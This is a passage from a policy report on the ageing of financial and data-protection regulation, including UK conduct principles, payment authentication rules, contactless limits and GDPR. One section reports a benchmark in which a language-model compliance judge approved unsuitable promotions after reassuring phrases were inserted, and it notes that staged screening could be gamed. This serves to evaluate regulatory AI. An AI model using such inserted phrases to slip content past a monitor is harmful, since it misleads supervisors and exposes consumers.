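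In a speech in March 2009, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles." He wanted supervisors to focus on outcomes, judge where a firm's plans were heading as well as what it had already done, and punish misconduct more severely, but he did not propose scrapping the principles. When Parliament replaced the FSA with two bodies in 2013, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is responsible for how firms treat customers, kept the principles.

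The FSA's record raises doubts about Schuett and colleagues' proposal to start with principles for AI, because the proposal relies on regulators' judgement. The FSA had far more experience of banks than any regulator has of AI developers, and it still failed to examine a bank that appeared to be thriving.

### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. British banks sold it alongside millions of loans and credit cards, often to people who could never have made a successful claim or who did not know they had bought it. The FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005 and wrote detailed rules for them. That September the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about PPI to the competition authorities.

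In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle the growing number of complaints. Firms had to judge old sales against the principles as well as the sales rules, and consider whether customers who had not complained were also owed money. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in the High Court. It argued that customers could not sue over a breach of the principles, so firms could not owe them compensation for one. It also argued that the FSA had already set out in detailed rules how firms should sell insurance, and could not use the principles to demand more.

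In April 2011 Mr Justice Ouseley rejected both arguments in *British Bankers' Association v FSA*. He described the principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". A firm must always comply with them, even if it has followed the specific rules. The banks abandoned their appeal within weeks. By the FCA's count, firms paid £38.3 billion in refunds and compensation from January 2011 until the scheme wound down after a complaints deadline in August 2019. Part of that sum followed from a separate 2014 Supreme Court ruling on undisclosed commissions, so the principles do not account for all of it.

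The judgment supports keeping a general duty alongside precise AI rules, because a gap in the detailed rules did not protect the banks. English courts might read an AI statute differently, so drafters would be wise to state that following the rules does not satisfy the duty.

The case also shows how slowly a principle can take effect. More than five years passed between the Citizens Advice complaint and the judgment, although PPI hardly changed in that time. The banks also had reason to complain about uncertainty, because the FSA was asking them to check sales from as early as 2005 against a list of common failings that it published in 2010. In Kaplow's terms, they received much of the detail after they had acted. The judge answered that the principles had been in force all along, which is correct in law but would not have helped an honest salesperson in 2005 who wanted to know how much they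 had to explain.

### The Consumer Duty

On 31 July 2023 the FCA added a twelfth principle, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". For most business with ordinary customers, it replaces the older duties to treat them fairly and communicate clearly. Three general requirements accompany the principle: firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also defines good outcomes in four areas: the design of products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support.

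This is close to an outcome-based duty, but firms do not have to guarantee results. A firm has not necessarily breached the duty if an investor understood the risks of a suitable product and then lost money. The test is what a prudent firm would reasonably have done. Firms must, however, collect evidence of what happens to their customers, compare results across groups, including vulnerable people, and fix the problems they find. Their boards must review the evidence at least once a year. For instance, a bank that replaces its telephone line with a chatbot would need to find out whether elderly customers give up on it more often than others.

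A one-sentence duty can be expensive because every firm has to work out what it means. Before introducing the Consumer Duty, the FCA estimated that firms would spend between about £0.7 billion and £2.4 billion preparing for it.

The FCA has applied the Consumer Duty to existing products, including guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the difference between a written-off car's value and what its owner paid or still owes for it. It found that insurers were paying out 6% of premiums in claims and that some sellers were keeping up to 70% as commission. In February 2024 it announced that firms with about 80% of the market had agreed to pause sales. The FCA already had rules on fair value in insurance, so the Consumer Duty was not solely responsible, but the pause did not require new legislation to cap commission.

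The FCA has found firms weaker at measurement. In 2024 it reviewed how twenty larger insurance firms monitored outcomes, and criticised some for recording whether they had completed a process instead of whether customers had benefited. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the AI industry. An outcome-based duty does not prevent this by itself, but it gives the supervisor a simple question to ask (what happened to the customers?) and a legal basis for insisting on an answer.

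Firms complain most about not knowing what the rules require of them. In its submission *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asks for clarity about how the Consumer Duty applies to particular uses of AI, especially where an unregulated technology company supplies the system. Its members disagreed over how much guidance they wanted. Some favoured non-binding worked examples, and others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where there was clear evidence of a problem. Worked examples raise Black's compliance paradox again, because each one helps firms that copy it but may discourage a firm that was planning something better.

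### Five AI principles that bind nobody

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government set out five AI principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services*, a statement by a professional body for financial advisers, lists their main ideas as safety and robustness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, and contestability and redress. Ministers did not put the principles into statute, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaches an existing duty. They resemble the FSA's principles on paper but are not backed by inspections or fines.

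In 2021 the UK government admitted that existing rules and norms were "in many cases not designed for modern technologies and business models" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). By then officials had also acknowledged that relying on separate regulators could produce contradictory requirements. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie and colleagues' history of the UK's approach, proposes keeping that approach flexible but giving it a legal footing for the most powerful systems, through a principles-based regulator that oversees their development.

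The voluntary status of the five principles mattered less in finance, because the FCA already had binding ones. It decided not to write rules specifically for AI. Actuarial Post's *FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* reports that Sheldon Mills, an FCA official who had worked on the Consumer Duty, described this approach as "outcomes-based and technology-neutral" when launching a review of AI's long-term effects. The FCA argues that the Consumer Duty could already lead a firm to tell customers when it uses AI, or to check that its systems do not discriminate against vulnerable people, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*.

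The other half of the FCA's approach is the Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms. It makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator would apply both regimes to AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). These agents can take actions such as moving money without a person approving each step.

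### The Treasury Committee and the FCA's reply

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how the FCA's consumer protection and accountability rules applied to AI. In April the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury rejected the criticism. FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that they pointed to existing rules that covered AI and promised to intervene in proportion to the risk.

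Mills's review appeared in the summer. It concluded that the existing framework was a "credible foundation", a phrase quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer. But it expected several parts of the framework to come under increasing pressure as AI changed from a tool that assists staff into one that acts by itself. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), lists the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime among those parts. The review left both unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the review made seven recommendations and that the FCA will re-examine within three to six months which activities its powers should cover.

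The FCA published the guidance on 19 October, nine months after the Committee asked for it. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and testing programmes. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running. The FCA also warned firms about depending too much on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

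Nine months is quick compared with the years a statute usually takes, but it is disputed whether the guidance fixed anything. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and prepare to show how they meet its expectations. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* said the regulator had detected problems at more than 200 firms and predicted tougher supervision and enforcement. If they are right, firms will learn more from the penalties than from the examples, much as the banks learned more from the PPI judgment than from the FSA's guidance.

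In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its basic position on financial firms has not changed since Rusu's comments a year earlier. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that responsibility stays with the business and its senior managers.

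### Where the regime is ageing

The Principles for Businesses bind only firms that need the FCA's authorisation, which makes them harder to apply to technology providers and social media platforms. A company that supplies a model to a hundred banks may not need authorisation. Each bank remains responsible for the model's mistakes, but it may have little power to inspect the model or persuade the supplier to change it.

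The scope of the regime has gone out of date before. British law exempted some interest-free credit from regulation if the borrower repaid it within a year in a few instalments, which suited ordinary invoices. Online "buy now, pay later" lenders then built a large business on the exemption. A duty to treat customers fairly would have suited these lenders, but it did not apply to them. In February 2021 the Woolard Review, which the FCA had commissioned, called for urgent regulation. The government set July 2026 as the start date, more than five years after the review.

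Another weakness is that asking each firm to behave reasonably does not address risks that no single firm creates. According to HSF Kramer, Mills's review identified shared dependence on the same AI systems as the most significant change for the FCA to watch, because the resulting risks fall outside the supervision of individual firms. If fifty lenders each chose the same well-tested model to decide when to cut customers' credit, every one of them might satisfy the Consumer Duty, and all fifty might still cut credit on the same morning. Someone with a view of the whole market has to deal with that risk.

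The wording of the principles has lasted well. The FCA replaced two of them for most retail customers mainly to raise the standard rather than to respond to new technology. On the definitions used here, the duties have a working life of at least twenty-five years. The boundary of what they cover has lasted less well, and supervision has at times been poor enough to make the wording irrelevant.

### Can a language model judge compliance?

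Language models might greatly reduce the work of judging cases under a principle. A supervisor that could check every advertisement against "fair, clear and not misleading" would have less need to convert the principle into precise rules. The FCA is interested in using AI itself. According to LawFuel, Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), the speech that accompanied the FCA's October guidance, described the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator".

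Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested how well such judging works. The benchmark contains 168 scenarios, all promotions for cryptoassets, which a model has to assess against either the FCA's rule that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading or the Consumer Duty. A hundred are ordinary cases. Others reword the material, fall close to the borderline, or insert reassuring phrases into promotions that break the rules. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Sarkar compared it with simpler methods, including a program that counts keywords. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

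| Test | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword counting, ordinary promotions | 52% | 54% |
| Language model, ordinary promotions | 96% | 74% |
| Language model, promotions with inserted phrases | 92% | 27% |

On ordinary promotions, the model did far better than keyword counting, which was little better than chance. But adding a sentence such as "Client can absorb a total loss" to an unsuitable promotion often made the model approve it under the Consumer Duty. Sarkar attributes this to the model giving too much weight to short factual statements. The fairness rule requires more general judgements, such as whether the promotion is balanced, and one added sentence rarely changes those.

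Another reason may be that the Consumer Duty is about what happens to customers, which the text of an advertisement can't establish. A human supervisor would ask the firm how it knew that the client could absorb the loss, whereas the model had only the firm's claim that the client could.

Sarkar also ran a judge from another developer, Kimi K2.6, and measured how far the two models agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.49 for ordinary Consumer Duty cases and 0.16 for those with inserted phrases. Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model and not in the test cases, but unclear test cases could also produce disagreement. The results show that the verdict can depend on which model the regulator buys, but not which of the two was right.

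The experiment is small, with only 28 promotions containing inserted phrases. Sarkar alone set the standards for the correct answers, and one model both wrote and judged most of the cases. That model, gpt-oss-120b, is also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may be harder to mislead. Still, the high score for fairness is encouraging, and cheap screening of advertisements already looks feasible for that rule.

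Sarkar tested screening in stages, using the keyword counter for clear cases and the language model only for doubtful ones. On ordinary promotions this worked nearly as well as using the model for everything. On fairness cases with inserted phrases it got every verdict wrong, because the keyword counter classed them all as clear and none reached the model. This should worry regulators who hope to save money by screening in stages, since firms that learned how the first stage worked could write their advertisements to suit it. To prevent that, supervisors would have to check a sample of approved promotions against the firms' own sales records, which is slower and more expensive than reading the advertisements.

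## Payment security standards and spending limits in Europe and the UK

The FCA's principles have lasted partly because they contain no numbers. European payment law contains many, such as how much a shopper can spend by tapping a card and how often a bank must recheck a customer's identity. Legislators left most of these numbers to regulators, who can change them without a new statute, so payment law is a good test of whether detailed rules set by regulators can keep up with technology.

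### Two proofs of identity

In November 2015 the EU adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). It requires banks and other payment firms to use "strong customer authentication" when a customer accesses their account online, makes an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The customer has to supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know (a password), something only they have (a phone or card), and something they are (a fingerprint or face).

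The two proofs must be independent, so that stealing one doesn't help a thief get the other. This is difficult when both are on the same phone, because malicious software might capture the password and also approve the payment. For online payments, the approval code must also be tied to a specific amount and recipient, so it stops working if a criminal changes the recipient after the customer has approved the payment.

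The directive left the details to technical standards. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, drafted them, and the European Commission could change the draft before adopting it as a delegated act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) states in its preamble that fraud methods constantly change, and the Commission chose not to require any specific technology for generating the codes.

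The EBA's *Final Report on the draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) lists nine exemptions, which contain most of the numerical limits. A bank may skip the second proof for a contactless payment of up to €50 if the customer has not exceeded a running total of €150 or five taps since the last check. For online purchases, the limit is €30.

One exemption has a limit that depends on the payment firm's fraud rate. A firm that screens online card payments for signs of fraud may skip the second proof of identity for payments up to €100 if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, up to €250 if the rate is at most 0.06%, and up to €500 if it is at most 0.01%. A firm whose fraud rate rises above one of these thresholds loses the higher limit without any amendment to the regulation.

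### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2015 | The EU adopts PSD2. |
| 27 November 2017 | The Commission adopts Regulation 2018/389. |
| 13 March 2018 | The regulation appears in the Official Journal and takes legal effect the next day. |
| 14 September 2019 | Firms have to start complying with the authentication rules. |
| 31 December 2020 | The EBA's extended deadline for online card payments passes. |
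| 14 March 2022 | The UK's extended deadline for online card payments passes. |
| 28 June 2023 | The Commission proposes to replace PSD2. |
| 25 July 2023 | The interval for rechecking identity on account access rises from 90 to 180 days. |
| 27 November 2025 | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on the replacement. |
| 29 October 2026 | The Council adopts it. |
| 14 December 2026 | Parliament is due to hold its final vote. |

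The rules took effect almost four years after the directive, and online shops were still not ready. An online card payment passes through the shop, the shop's payment provider, a card network and the customer's bank, and all of them needed new software. If one lacked it, the bank would have had to refuse the payment. The EBA could not move a date fixed in EU law, but in June 2019, twelve weeks before the start, it told national regulators that they could give firms more time. The law firm Garrigues' *PSD2* notes that the Bank of Spain was among those that did. That October the EBA set the end of 2020 as the deadline for everyone.

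The FCA initially allowed British firms 18 months, then added six because of the pandemic, and then another six. British regulators therefore began enforcing the rule for online card payments two and a half years after it started and more than six years after the directive. The delay came from the time firms took to build the systems. It doesn't support the argument that AI law is futile, because that argument predicts that a rule will arrive after the technology has moved on, and stolen card numbers were as big a problem in 2022 as in 2015.

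### Codes by text message

Before 2019, many banks approved an online purchase if the shopper typed in the card details and a code that the bank had sent by text message. In a June 2019 opinion, the EBA said this was only one proof of identity, not the two that banks tended to assume. The code shows that the shopper has the phone's SIM card, but card details are printed on the card for anyone to copy, so they count neither as something only the customer knows nor as something only the customer has. Banks had to add a password or switch to another method, such as fingerprint approval in an app.

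Security specialists complained instead that text messages are not safe. Criminals can persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and in 2017 thieves exploited weaknesses in the phone network to intercept German customers' codes and take money from their accounts. The US standards agency NIST restricted the use of text messages for authentication in its guidelines that year. In the EU, they are still lawful as one of the two proofs.

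The directive's open wording let banks switch to approval in an app without any change in the law, but it also let slower banks keep using text-message codes, which specialists already distrusted. A rule requiring those codes would have been much worse. The directive was still more specific than it needed to be, because it required the two proofs to come from different categories. In its 2023 proposal, the Commission suggested allowing both to come from the same category, provided that they stayed independent.

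### From 90 days to 180

PSD2 also gave outside apps access to bank accounts with the customer's permission, so a budgeting app can show someone's balances at several banks on one screen. Under Regulation 2018/389, a bank could let the customer see balances and recent transactions without a full identity check, as long as it ran one the first time and at least every 90 days after that.

Even if every bank applied the exemption, someone with accounts at five banks would have to prove their identity about twenty times a year to keep the app working. The exemption was optional, and some banks demanded the check more often. The EBA said that frequent checks and inconsistent use of the exemption were harming the apps' services. In October 2021 it proposed requiring banks to apply the exemption and extending the interval between checks to 180 days. It kept both changes after receiving more than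 1,200 responses to its consultation.

The Commission adopted the amendment on 3 August 2022, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 5 December, according to the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2022). Banks had to apply it from 25 July 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022). So it took 21 months to replace one number with another that the regulator had chosen at the outset. The EBA said it had gone as far as it legally could, because its other ideas would have required changes to the directive. A consultancy then asked the EBA whether the new wording let customers see either their balance or their last 90 days of transactions, but not both.

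The UK kept Regulation 2018/389 as domestic law when it left the EU, but the FCA dealt with the same problem differently. It consulted in January 2021, and 14 months later, in March 2022, it stopped requiring banks to recheck customers who used an app. Instead, the app has to ask its users every 90 days whether they still consent.

The 90-day figure had been a guess, and experience showed that it was inconvenient and did little good. Neither regulator thought it had become less secure, so this is closer to Diver's problem of a rule that produces the wrong results from the start than to a law made outdated by new technology.

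### The contactless limit

The British limit on contactless card payments is easier to follow, because for most of its history it was one number.

| Start | Limit | How long it lasted | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | £10 | 30 months | Launch of contactless cards |
| March 2010 | £15 | 27 months | Wider use |
| June 2012 | £20 | 39 months | Wider use |
| September 2015 | £30 | 55 months | Wider use; the average supermarket bill was about £25 |
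| April 2020 | £45 | 18 months | The pandemic |
| October 2021 | £100 | 53 months | Habits formed in the pandemic |
| March 2026 | Each firm decides | Still in force | Inflation, customer demand and new technology |

The six limits lasted about three years on average. Inflation explains little of the increase between 2007 and 2021, when prices rose roughly 40% and the limit rose tenfold. The early increases came as shoppers and banks got used to a new way of paying and fraud stayed low. The increase to £45 was a response to the pandemic, when people did not want to touch keypads. Inflation matters more for the latest change, since what £100 bought in October 2021 would have cost over £120 in 2026.

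The card industry set the UK contactless limit until September 2019, after which the limit also had to stay within the €50 ceiling in Regulation 2018/389. The increase to £45 brought it close to that ceiling. Once the UK was outside the EU's rules, the FCA could change the ceiling itself. It consulted on a £100 limit in late January 2021 and had changed the rule by 3 March, about five weeks later. Banks and shops then needed until October to reprogram their terminals, which took much longer than changing the rule. In the EU, the 2022 amendment left the €50 ceiling unchanged, although euro-area prices have risen by about a quarter since 2019.

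Technology affected the limit mostly by making it irrelevant for some shoppers. A phone that checks its owner's face or fingerprint before paying supplies both proofs, so it does not need the exemption. Linklaters points out that digital wallets can therefore support higher limits than cards. By 2026 someone could pay £400 by tapping a phone but not by tapping the physical card linked to it.

On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed both the £100 contactless limit and the running limit of £300 or five taps. Only firms with strong fraud controls may set their own limits, and they must consider the Consumer Duty when they change them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a firm is outside the exemption. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that banks held off changing their limits. Customers still get their money back if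 someone steals their card, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The FCA has in effect replaced numerical limits with an outcome that firms must achieve, much as the EU did for online payments in 2017.

This was a reasonable time to drop the fixed contactless limit. Almost 95% of eligible in-store card payments were contactless in 2024, according to Barclays research quoted in NPA's *Contactless Limits* (2026), so banks have a great deal of data about who commits fraud and how. A regulator setting the first limit in 2007 had no such data, and an outcome-based duty would not have been much use then because no one could have said what a normal fraud rate was.

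### Fraud before and after

The authentication rules seem to have reduced fraud considerably, even though several of their details were out of date or unenforced for years. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, losses from criminals using stolen card details online or by phone fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, although people were buying far more online. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that fraud on cards issued in the EU and its neighbours also fell, from €1.87 billion in 2019 to €1.53 billion in 2021. As a share of spending, it fell from 0.036% to 0.028%, the lowest since the ECB's records began.

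The second proof of identity does not explain the whole fall in fraud. Over the same period, banks got better at spotting suspicious payments, which Regulation 2018/389 also required, and the pandemic changed what people bought. A comparison between places gives some evidence that the second proof helped. In 2024 the EBA and the European Central Bank reported that the fraud rate on card payments was about ten times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the payer may not have been asked for a second proof. Payments abroad would be riskier anyway, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

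Criminals also changed their methods. If a bank demands two proofs before it moves money, the easiest approach is to persuade the customer to supply them. In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money personally, for instance after a caller posing as the bank's fraud department says the account is under attack. UK Finance put losses from these scams at £456 million in 2019 and £583 million in 2021. They had fallen to £451 million by 2024, but that year losses from stolen card details rose by 11%, which UK Finance linked to criminals tricking people into handing over their one-time codes.

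Recent Irish figures are worse. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments reached €179 million in 2025, up 27% in a year. Providers resident in Ireland recorded losses of €112.7 million, and their customers bore about three-quarters of that (€84 million). These totals cover every kind of payment fraud, so they don't measure how well authentication works, but they show that customers can lose heavily while the authentication rules are fully in force.

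### Who pays when the customer is fooled

PSD2 requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice applied this duty in the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the criminal took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her first and could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence (Court of Justice of the EU, *Payment services*, 2026). A bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports it.

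The duty easily covered a scam that its drafters probably never pictured, but only because the criminal made the transfer himself. If he had persuaded the victim to make it, the payment would have counted as authorised and the bank would not have owed her an immediate refund, even though she would have been just as badly deceived.

In September 2016 the British consumer association Which? made a formal complaint that banks were doing too little for victims of authorised push payment scams. Some banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019, and a 2023 law required the payments regulator to make refunds compulsory. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost.

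The EU will replace PSD2 with a third directive (PSD3), which works through national laws, and a Payment Services Regulation, which applies directly. The Council's register records a vote of 27 to 0 on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). If the final vote goes through on 14 December, most of the regulation will apply from late 2028 at the earliest, more than five years after the Commission proposed it.

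The new refund duty covers consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, through a phone number, email address or other channel that appears to belong to the bank. The consumer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. The Portugal Brief points out that the duty does not cover someone who sends money to a criminal posing as a relative on WhatsApp, a police officer or an investment adviser. The British rule covers all three. The EU has written one type of scam into a regulation that only the full legislative procedure can change, and criminals can get around it by posing as someone other than the victim's bank.

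### Which parts aged

In the table below, the date of the first clear evidence of trouble is when a regulator proposed a change or, for refunds, when Which? complained or the Commission proposed new legislation.

| Provision | Start | First clear evidence | Replacement | Working life | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day identity check, EU | September 2019 | October 2021 | July 2023 | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 9 months |
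| 90-day identity check, UK | September 2019 | January 2021 | March 2022 | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 2 months |
| €50 contactless ceiling, UK | September 2019 | January 2021 | March 2021 | 1 year 4 months | 5 weeks |
| £100 contactless ceiling, UK | March 2021 | September 2025 | March 2026 | 4 years 6 months | 6 months |
| Refunds only for unauthorised payments, UK | November 2009 | September 2016 | October 2024 | 6 years 10 months | 8 years |
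| Refunds only for unauthorised payments, EU | November 2009 | June 2023 | Late 2028 at the earliest | 13 years 7 months | Over 5 years |

The numbers in the rules went out of date first, and regulators updated them fairly quickly. Some of these changes were not strictly responses to outdated rules, since the pandemic and inconvenience prompted them. The long life of the EU's refund rules also overstates how well they held up, because EU officials were slower than British ones to act on a scam that British consumers had been complaining about since 2016.

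The duty to authenticate customers has not needed replacing in seven years, and the new package keeps it. The refund rule has a precise deadline, but it covered only "unauthorised" payments, and regulators could not change that wording because it was in primary legislation. The outdated contactless limit made people enter a PIN more often than necessary, whereas the gap in the refund rule left British victims of one kind of scam with losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

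Other definitions in PSD2 had similar problems. For example, it described a payment instrument as a "personalised" device, which risked leaving out prepaid cards with no name printed on them, according to the preamble of the final compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The preamble also summarises the Commission's evaluation, which judged PSD2 largely successful but found that national authorities applied it inconsistently. Legislators responded by moving many of the rules into a regulation and making them "more detailed, thus minimising the margin for interpretation". This should make enforcement more consistent across countries, but it also puts more of the detail in legislation, which is the slowest place to correct it.

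AI agents that shop on people's behalf could make the authentication duty hard to meet. Regulation 2018/389 lets a customer approve a maximum when the final amount is unknown. But PSD2 also requires the approval to be linked to a specific payee, and someone who tells an agent to find the cheapest kettle does not know who the seller will be. The EBA could not remove that requirement by amending the technical standards, because it is in the directive.

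## European data protection law since 1995

Data protection law has a longer record than payment law, and it applies directly to AI because companies train language models on text that contains a great deal of personal information. It combines broad principles, a much more specific rule about cookies, and regulators' guidance on both. All three have faced the same changes in technology, so their histories are easy to compare.

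### The principles

The EU's *Directive 95/46* (1995) bound anyone who handled "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Member states had until October 1998 to write it into national law, with some freedom over how. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) replaced it in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Search engines, smartphones, social networks and an advertising industry that tracks people across the web emerged between the two laws, but the wording of the principles barely changed.

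| Principle | 1995 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "processed fairly and lawfully" | "processed lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner" |
| Purpose limitation | Collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" | The same |
| Minimisation | "adequate, relevant and not excessive" | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" |
| Accuracy | "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", with every reasonable step taken to erase or correct errors | The same, but the organisation must erase or correct errors without delay |
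| Security | A duty in a separate article | One of the principles |
| Accountability | The organisation must ensure that it complies | It must also be able to prove that it does |

Most of the 1995 wording came from a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, so parts of it are now 45 years old.

Courts have applied the principles to technologies that their drafters could not have had in mind. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Spaniard whose name, typed into Google, brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay off debts. Google did not exist when the EU adopted the directive. The court held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data it handles, that lawfully published information can become irrelevant over time, and that Google had to remove the links from searches for his name.

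The directive also set a procedure that did not last, under which organisations generally had to notify their national regulator before processing personal data by computer, stating the purpose, the kinds of data and the recipients. The idea dates from the 1970s, when computers were rare enough for Sweden to require a licence for each computerised register of people. By the time the Commission proposed abolishing notification in January 2012, practically every business with a customer list was supposed to notify its regulator. EU legislators conceded in the GDPR's preamble that the duty cost money and did not always improve protection. They replaced it with a duty to keep internal records and, for risky projects, to assess the dangers beforehand.

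### Cookies

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, for instance to keep them logged in or to recognise them on other sites. In 2002 the EU's ePrivacy Directive required websites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 amendment required websites to get consent before storing a cookie from May 2011, unless the cookie is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. Websites show cookie banners to get this consent.

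The Commission proposed a replacement in January 2017. It said that people were accepting cookies without understanding the requests, and that the rule was too broad because it covered harmless cookies and too narrow because it did not clearly cover newer techniques, such as recognising a device by its settings. Only legislators could exempt harmless cookies, but regulators could deal with the newer techniques themselves, and in 2024 they published a broad reading of the rule that includes tracking pixels and tracking links.

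The EU has not managed to replace its 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which contains the cookie rules. The replacement was supposed to take effect with the GDPR in May 2018, but national governments took four years to agree on a position, their talks with the European Parliament stalled, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. That November, the Commission tried again with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the rest has not become law.

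The boldest proposal in the package would let people set their preference once, in the browser, and require websites to respect it. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that governments in the Council wanted to delete this article after intensive lobbying. The position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 does not require browsers to offer this setting, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). It makes websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and it exempts cookies that cap advertisements or measure contextual advertising, which is matched to the page rather than the reader's history (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the reform will have taken more than ten years.

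The disagreement behind this delay is about advertising money and has little to do with technology. Websites still use cookies much as they did in 2009, and everyone involved knows what is wrong with the banners.

The cookie rule has faults, but regulators have found it easy to enforce. An inspector can load a page and see whether it stores a tracking cookie before the visitor has clicked anything. Each national regulator can also enforce the rule independently, whereas under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. Google's base is in Ireland, so the French regulator has used the cookie rule against it, with fines of €100 million in 2020 and €325 million in 2025, the second partly for advertisements in Gmail.

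### What counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers only data about identifiable people, so a company that makes its data truly anonymous falls outside it. In 1995 and again in 2016, legislators told courts to consider the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, instead of listing what makes someone identifiable. Those means change with technology. A set of medical notes without names might have been anonymous in 2014 and be personal data now, if a language model can match the details to old newspaper stories. The definition adapts without being amended, which helps to explain why it has lasted, but a company can never be sure that its data will remain anonymous.

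In April 2014 the EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion on how to tell whether data is anonymous. It set three tests: whether someone could single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer facts about them. It was also strict about shared data. If a hospital removed the names from patient records, sent them to a laboratory and kept the originals, the laboratory's copy was still personal data.

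By 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, had planned an update in its work programme. Before the EDPB produced it, the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountants Deloitte without having told the shareholders it would. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, the judgment of 4 September 2025 held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

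That did not excuse the agency. The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data, and the agency knew then whose comments they were.

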